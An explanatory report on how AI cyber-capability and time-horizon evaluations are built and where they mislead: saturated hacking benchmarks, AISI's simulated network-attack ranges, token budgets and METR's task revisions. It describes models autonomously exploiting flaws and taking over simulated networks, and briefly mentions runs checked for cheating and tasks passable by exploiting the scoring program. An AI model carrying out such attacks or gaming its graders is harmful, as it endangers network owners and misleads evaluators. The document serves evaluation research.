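A test is saturated when models score so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test still shows a minimum level of skill. Mythos Preview attempted each of 35 professional-level tasks ten times and succeeded every time. This still leaves some doubt about individual tasks, since a model that solves a task 74% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

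But a test can't show which of two models is better if both get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 1.00 on Cybench, yet they differ widely on harder work. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a test from those flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview attacked the software reliably, using four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

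A saturated test also can't show whether skill has levelled off or is still rising fast, because successive models all score 100%. If a company had set a threshold at 80% of the tasks, a perfect score would show that a model was past it but not how far past. That matters because safeguards that are adequate just above the threshold may be too weak for a much more capable model.

Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause the catastrophic damage its policy covers. It restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Judged by Cybench alone, Mythos Preview would have looked no more dangerous than Opus 4.6, which was already generally available.

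### Ceilings below 100%

A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are unsolvable or badly specified. The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had this effect, and two newer hacking tests have similar problems.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and the source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems scored about 20% when the test came out. Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

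Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which caps scores at about 95%. Epoch AI suspects that the true ceiling is lower because the instructions do not make clear that a crash counts only if it comes from the described flaw. A model may therefore crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit. When any crash counts, the best models succeed at least 95% of the time, so Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated.

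*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The model starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs the model's own code on the target and retrieves a flag. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the attack used the intended flaw. The 898 flaws come from ordinary applications, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel.

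The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of these flaws can lead to such an attack when standard defences are off, so Epoch AI estimated the maximum at 65%, or about 584 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157, which is 17% of the full set and 27% of the estimated maximum. GPT-5.5 exploited 120, which is 13% of the full set and 21% of the estimated maximum.

Uncertainty about the ceiling matters much more for CyberGym, where scores are high, than for ExploitGym, where both models have plenty of room to improve under any plausible ceiling. A CyberGym score of 83% is 87% of the maximum if the ceiling is 95%, but 98% if the ceiling is 85%.

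A difficult test has the opposite problem: it barely separates the less capable models. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12, Opus 4.7 7 and GLM-5.1 4, each less than 2% of the set. The two-hour limit may also have lowered the scores. Based on the published averages, Mythos Preview's unsuccessful attempts lasted about 112 minutes, so many probably ran out of time.

### How common saturation is

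*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but don't score close to that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

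They measure this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap that chance alone might produce. The index approaches 1 as the top scores converge. It is 0.37 when the gap equals what chance might produce and 0.78 when the gap is half that.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more). Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four benchmarks were private. Privacy can keep answers from leaking, but models can still become good enough to solve every task.

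The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index can be high on a test where every model does equally badly. The index also depends on how much noise the researchers assume. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to stop very large tests from dominating. When they tried other assumptions, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only about a fifth remained in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of benchmark saturate than about the exact proportion that have.

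The result also depends on which models are compared. For the four Cybench scores in the Mythos Preview card, with the lowest used in place of the fifth-best, the index is only 0.48. Leaving out Opus 4.5, the oldest of the four models, raises it to 0.78.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in spring 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests were close to saturation, so they could not have shown a large difference.

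Anthropic also said that no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it released the model. ExploitGym and a second test, *ExploitBench* (2026), appeared the following month. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards full control, so it can measure progress that a pass-or-fail test would not.

Epoch AI then combined about fifteen tests into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. Such indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In a simple version, a model of ability a has an expected score of 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d))) on a test of difficulty d. The following numbers are invented.

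| | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 4 | 98% | 27% |
| Model with ability 5 | 99% | 50% |

The two models differ in ability by the same amount in both columns, but the gap between their scores is 1 point on the old test and 23 on the new one. The method fits all the scores together, so it can place both models on one scale even if some results are missing. Epoch AI also adjusted some scores for ceilings below 100%, because faulty tasks would otherwise make the best models look less able than they are.

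On this index, Mythos Preview reached its level about 7 months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would predict (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model, but the intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, and an Anthropic test on blockchain contracts. Anthropic calculates a similar index of general capability and calls the selection of benchmarks that index's greatest source of uncertainty. Some of Epoch AI's tests overlap. ExploitGym takes many of its software flaws from CyberGym, and the Institute's capture-the-flag exercises count as four tests, one for each level of difficulty.

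The underlying data are uneven too. Epoch AI read some values off published graphs, and companies ran many of the tests themselves. Most scores are for single attempts, but others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. The method can account for this difference if every model on a given test gets the same number of attempts, but it can't correct for a company testing its own model with a better scaffold.

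A single number also hides differences between skills. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did better overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited more Linux kernel flaws (22 versus 12). The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws rather than how well they find new ones. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code, and the practical evidence was mixed. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in free credits, so the increase may be partly due to more searching. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

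*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test that includes discovery. It has 920 vulnerabilities, and models must find a flaw, prove that it is real and repair it.

Models already score high on the newer tests. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench in June, a month after the test appeared. The newer tests still separate some recent models, though. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

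### One test name, two scales

Sometimes two scores also can't be compared because the test changed but kept its name. OpenAI reports results on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from a public collection, NYU CTF Bench. Epoch AI found that these results come from two setups, an "original" one for o3 and earlier models and a "refactored" one for GPT-5 and later models. Epoch AI treats the two setups as separate tests.

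No model has a score on both setups, so a rise from o3 to GPT-5 could come from the model, the new setup or both. The Cyber-ECI links the two series only through other tests that models from both periods have taken.

The scoring rule also matters. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each task and reports pass@12, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. OpenAI says it records this "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success in any of the 16 is enough, and the chance rises to 81%.

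Allowing many attempts makes sense when attackers can easily retry. Anthropic argues that repeated runs better reflect what a motivated attacker or defender would do. But if a failed attempt would alert the target, the single-attempt success rate is more relevant.

Pass@12 also saturates much sooner than pass@1. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts at every task would score about 99% on pass@12, and a model twice as reliable would score almost exactly 100%.

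## Simulated network attacks and the effect of the token budget

Capture-the-flag exercises test hacking skills one at a time, whereas an attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. Scores on these ranges can be too low if the model has a small token budget. The first ranges also had no defenders, so success on them can overstate what the model would achieve against a well-protected company.

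### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI explicitly directs it to attack.

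Each step is a milestone toward the final objective. The partial score is the share of the 32 equally weighted milestones that the model reaches. A run is a full completion only if the model reaches the end. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the software shows the model whether it has finished the task, but not its partial progress. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog.

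Average steps and full completions can give different impressions of the same model. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged only about 18, so most of its lead came from the complete runs.

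Evaluators can also misread a failure if they don't check where the model stopped. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The result is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. A test limited to 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, even by a later version of Mythos Preview that finished 6 of 10 attempts with the full budget.

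The average number of steps also kept rising as AISI raised the budget, though some of the averages come from few runs. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with the full 100 million tokens, but four older models only five times each. It stopped the oldest two, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the curves had flattened by 100 million tokens. Of the five models they examined, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to lack the skill to get further. Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

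These labels depend on very small differences. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end of the curve as

g = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log₁₀ 2,

and call growth weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average by 0.6 points, which gives a g of about 2.1. A curve therefore counts as flat only if no run gained a single step in the second half of the budget, and one extra step anywhere is enough to count as growth. AISI itself expects that scores would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

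Larger budgets also help on shorter hacking tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular each reran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

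Larger budgets help partly because longer tasks need more tokens. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time the task takes a skilled person. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a real attack.

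### Why a fixed budget gives a repeatable underestimate

A token limit, like a weak scaffold, holds back every run in the same way, so repeating the test does not reveal the problem. If success follows the pattern AISI found, the success rate S with a budget of T tokens is roughly

S = a + b log₂ T,

where b is the gain from each doubling. A user who spends M dollars at a price of p dollars per token gets T = M/p tokens. Halving the price therefore helps as much as doubling the spending, and both add b to the success rate. A test with a fixed T misses both changes.

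AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an average gain of about 5.4 points each time the budget doubles. At that rate, the model would cross a company's capability threshold of 20% at about 14 million tokens. A user could reach that budget by spending seven times as much, or by waiting until the price of tokens fell to a seventh. Evaluators who repeated the test with 2 million tokens would still get 5%.

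With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular suggests choosing a realistic budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high with a small budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

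That point is a good guide to what a criminal who attacks many companies would spend. A government trying to break into one particular network might spend far more, so a test that stopped at the cheapest budget would understate what the government could do. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on ways to check whether more tokens would still let a model solve new tasks.

### Later results on the same ranges

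AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The table also includes GPT-5.5, whose first results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
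|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in the later report | Never in the first report |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, although the Cooling Tower results also suggest improvement.

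### Attacks without defenders

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

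Alerts could matter a great deal because AI attackers have tended to be conspicuous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by the models then available were noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of simulated networks, found that they could get past some defences but left warning signals. Both judgements predate the strongest current models.

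A small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes The Last Ones in 60% of attempts, and each of the 32 steps carries an independent 5% chance that a defender notices and ends the attack. Only 19% of attempts would escape detection, and the success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, the success rate would be about 43%. These detection rates are invented, and the two ranges give no way to estimate the real ones.

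The absence of defenders may also exaggerate the benefit of a large token budget. In these ranges, a model can use extra tokens to try one attack after another without risking detection. On a monitored network, each new attempt could raise an alarm, so 100 million tokens might help an attacker less than the curves suggest.

The results are more directly relevant to the many real organisations with weak defences, though. AISI also had models look for weaknesses in one of its own systems. One model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This was only one system, but the result suggests that models can also use such skills outside networks built for testing.

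RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders and that ranges without them may soon saturate. AISI made the same argument in April and said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for an attacker. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models received only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

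AISI tested three OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs, and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
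| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range had taken five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The two strongest models both solved every completed run, so the success rate cannot distinguish them. They still differ in time and cost, as the newer model needed well under half as much of each.

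The token budget again made a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least six of its 12 successful runs into failures. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Zero Energy has only some of the missing defences. Its machines run automated protection software, but no person or AI system watches for an attack and responds. A network configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well with the simulation software.

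The network is also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it separately.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' hacking skill, since a better scaffold or a larger token budget could reveal more of it. But the results are not a floor on the models' chance of success against a company with a good security team, which could be lower than on Zero Energy.

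The newest results include AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. They performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, remove its safeguards and set their own token budget.

### The time-horizon trend

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI uses its shorter hacking tasks for this because two ranges were too few. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, for an 80% chance of success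 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

According to AISI, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The Decoder describes a separate study by the research firm Lyptus that found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and 2 million tokens, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both show rapid growth.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but the tasks were too short to show by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. To set a reliable upper limit on the horizon, the task length at which success drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model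 to fail some of the time.

AISI keeps the low token limit and a simple scaffold partly because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. But the result depends heavily on the limit chosen. For the leading models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the set is that long.

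The token limit also affects the apparent rate of progress. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of five months at the smaller budget would then be about three months at the larger one.

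## METR's time horizon when tasks and software are replaced

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon that AISI uses for hacking, as a way to express what models can do in human terms. METR applies it to software work in general. In January 2026, METR replaced or revised many of the tasks behind its estimates and all of the software that runs them. It then had to find out whether a one-hour horizon still meant the same thing.

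### From task times to a horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but that 29% of the tasks have no usable measured time and METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

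METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small separate set of tasks, then has the model attempt every task in the main set six times. It checks suspicious runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is 50%.

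Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with a horizon h of 2 hours and b = 0.7 fits these invented results almost perfectly. The evaluators then replace the eight-hour tasks with others that also take people eight hours but suit the model better, and it solves 40% of them. With equal numbers of tasks at each length, refitting the curve raises h to about 3.2 hours. That is an increase of more than 60%, although the model and its results on the shorter tasks haven't changed.

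A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs were independent and only task length mattered, the figure would be about 60%. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information, and most of the uncertainty about a horizon comes from the choice of tasks.

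### The January 2026 revision

Version 1.0 of the measure, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR also revised 53 of the existing tasks, changing the definition, the human completion time or both. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring program.

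The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1.

The interval understates the uncertainty because METR calculates it by resampling the tasks and runs, treating every human time as exact. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old set, and used estimates for the other 26.

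*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later analysis posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. That figure covers errors that differ from task to task and partly cancel out. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

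The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A shared error multiplies all the horizons by about the same factor, so it barely affects their growth rate. But if METR tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### Running the same models on Vivaria and Inspect

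METR had run version 1.0 on Vivaria, a system it built itself in 2023. For version 1.1 it moved to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To measure the effect, it carried out a bridging study, which means running the same models on the old and new versions of a test. Five models attempted the old tasks on both systems, with these horizons in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
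| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The new values all lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is a weak check on whether the software changed the results. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which stayed the same here. For Opus 4.5, the Vivaria interval ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so even after a 60% drop caused by the software, the new value would still have been within it.

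METR therefore also used paired t-tests. For each model, it compared the success rate on every task under the two systems and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. Comparing each task with itself keeps the large differences in difficulty between tasks from hiding a small effect of the software.

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 42 minutes longer on Inspect, but the paired test found no significant difference, so the increase may be noise. In METR's task-by-task comparison, Vivaria gave the higher average score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were significant, and METR found no common cause for the outliers.

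Differences of this size are tolerable for tracking a trend, but the higher Vivaria results for GPT-4o and o3 would be the ones to use for a decision about a capability threshold.

### Separating the new tasks from the new software

Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. One version of GPT-4, known as 1106, fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both figures combine the effects of new tasks and new software. Telling the two apart requires results for all four combinations, which METR published for three models (again in minutes):

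| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Most of the change in o3's horizon came from the new tasks. They raised it by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect, while switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. GPT-4o's fell by almost half in total, and the tasks and the software contributed about equally, although METR rounded the figures for the new tasks to whole minutes.

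METR ran an older version of GPT-4, called 0314, on the new tasks with Vivaria before the model was retired. Its time horizon fell 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and the switch to Inspect did not contribute to that fall. Overall, the evidence supports METR's view that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes, but it does not show how much of GPT-5's 55% change came from each.

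The revision tended to lower the horizons of old models and raise those of new ones, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better overall and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is reasonable for a research chart, but it would be more of a problem for a company that had set a threshold at, say, three hours, because GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in December and above it in January.

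The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but METR warns that this interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study that reuses METR's data, reports that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, and cautions that they are not independent replications. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. For the same reason, the 34-day drop is more notable than it would be with entirely new tasks.

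### Models that METR could not retest

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Others had been so far behind the best models at release that they would hardly affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls, which would again have raised doubts about whether the results were comparable.

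For the long-run trend, METR combined the version 1.0 horizons of those three models with the new estimates. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. This match is limited evidence that the trend is robust, because the three earliest points are identical in both versions and are so far from the rest in time that they strongly influence the slope. The comparison since 2023 is more informative, and it shows a change in the doubling time.

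Outside evaluators can do this kind of check only until the developer withdraws the model. After that, they can't run the model on a new test or directly convert its old score. METR ran two models, GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in time, but only with the old software.

### Horizons above 16 hours

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged task set in version 1.1 as "nearly saturated". In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there were few long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

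In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. The correction changed some published horizons even though the models, tasks and software stayed the same, so the statistical method is part of the configuration too.

On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has almost no tasks longer than that. Its estimated horizon then depends on b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a horizon of about 73 hours if b is 1 and about 141 hours if b is 0.7. The estimate of b depends on the few failures on the longest tasks, so one badly written task among them can change the horizon by days.

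### Equal steps on the chart

METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for models at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time increases, which would make every doubling of the horizon the same gain in ability. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models and allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to depart from a steady rate where the data did.

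Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for a model. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line METR assumes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models on some families of related tasks and predicted the results on others. Their predictions were better than those of a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual AI models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the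 same. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for older AI models more than those for recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI model an ability score, with no reference to minutes. After simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where their translation into human time is wrong.

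The analysis assumes that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times are sound. It also extends only to the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might level off again for longer tasks. Horizons could then jump from a week to a month with little gain in ability, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

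METR published its next major revision, version 2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence on how public models might speed up AI research. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

With the longer tasks, METR could again measure the time horizons of the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

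That is roughly 110 days, which falls between two figures from January: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new doubling time therefore doesn't show by itself that progress has sped up or slowed down, but it does suggest that rapid growth continued past the point where the old tasks ran out. Human times are increasingly hard to measure at this length, because each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week, and METR's usual four attempts would take a month of work.

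Other tasks in the update have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

METR had already found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

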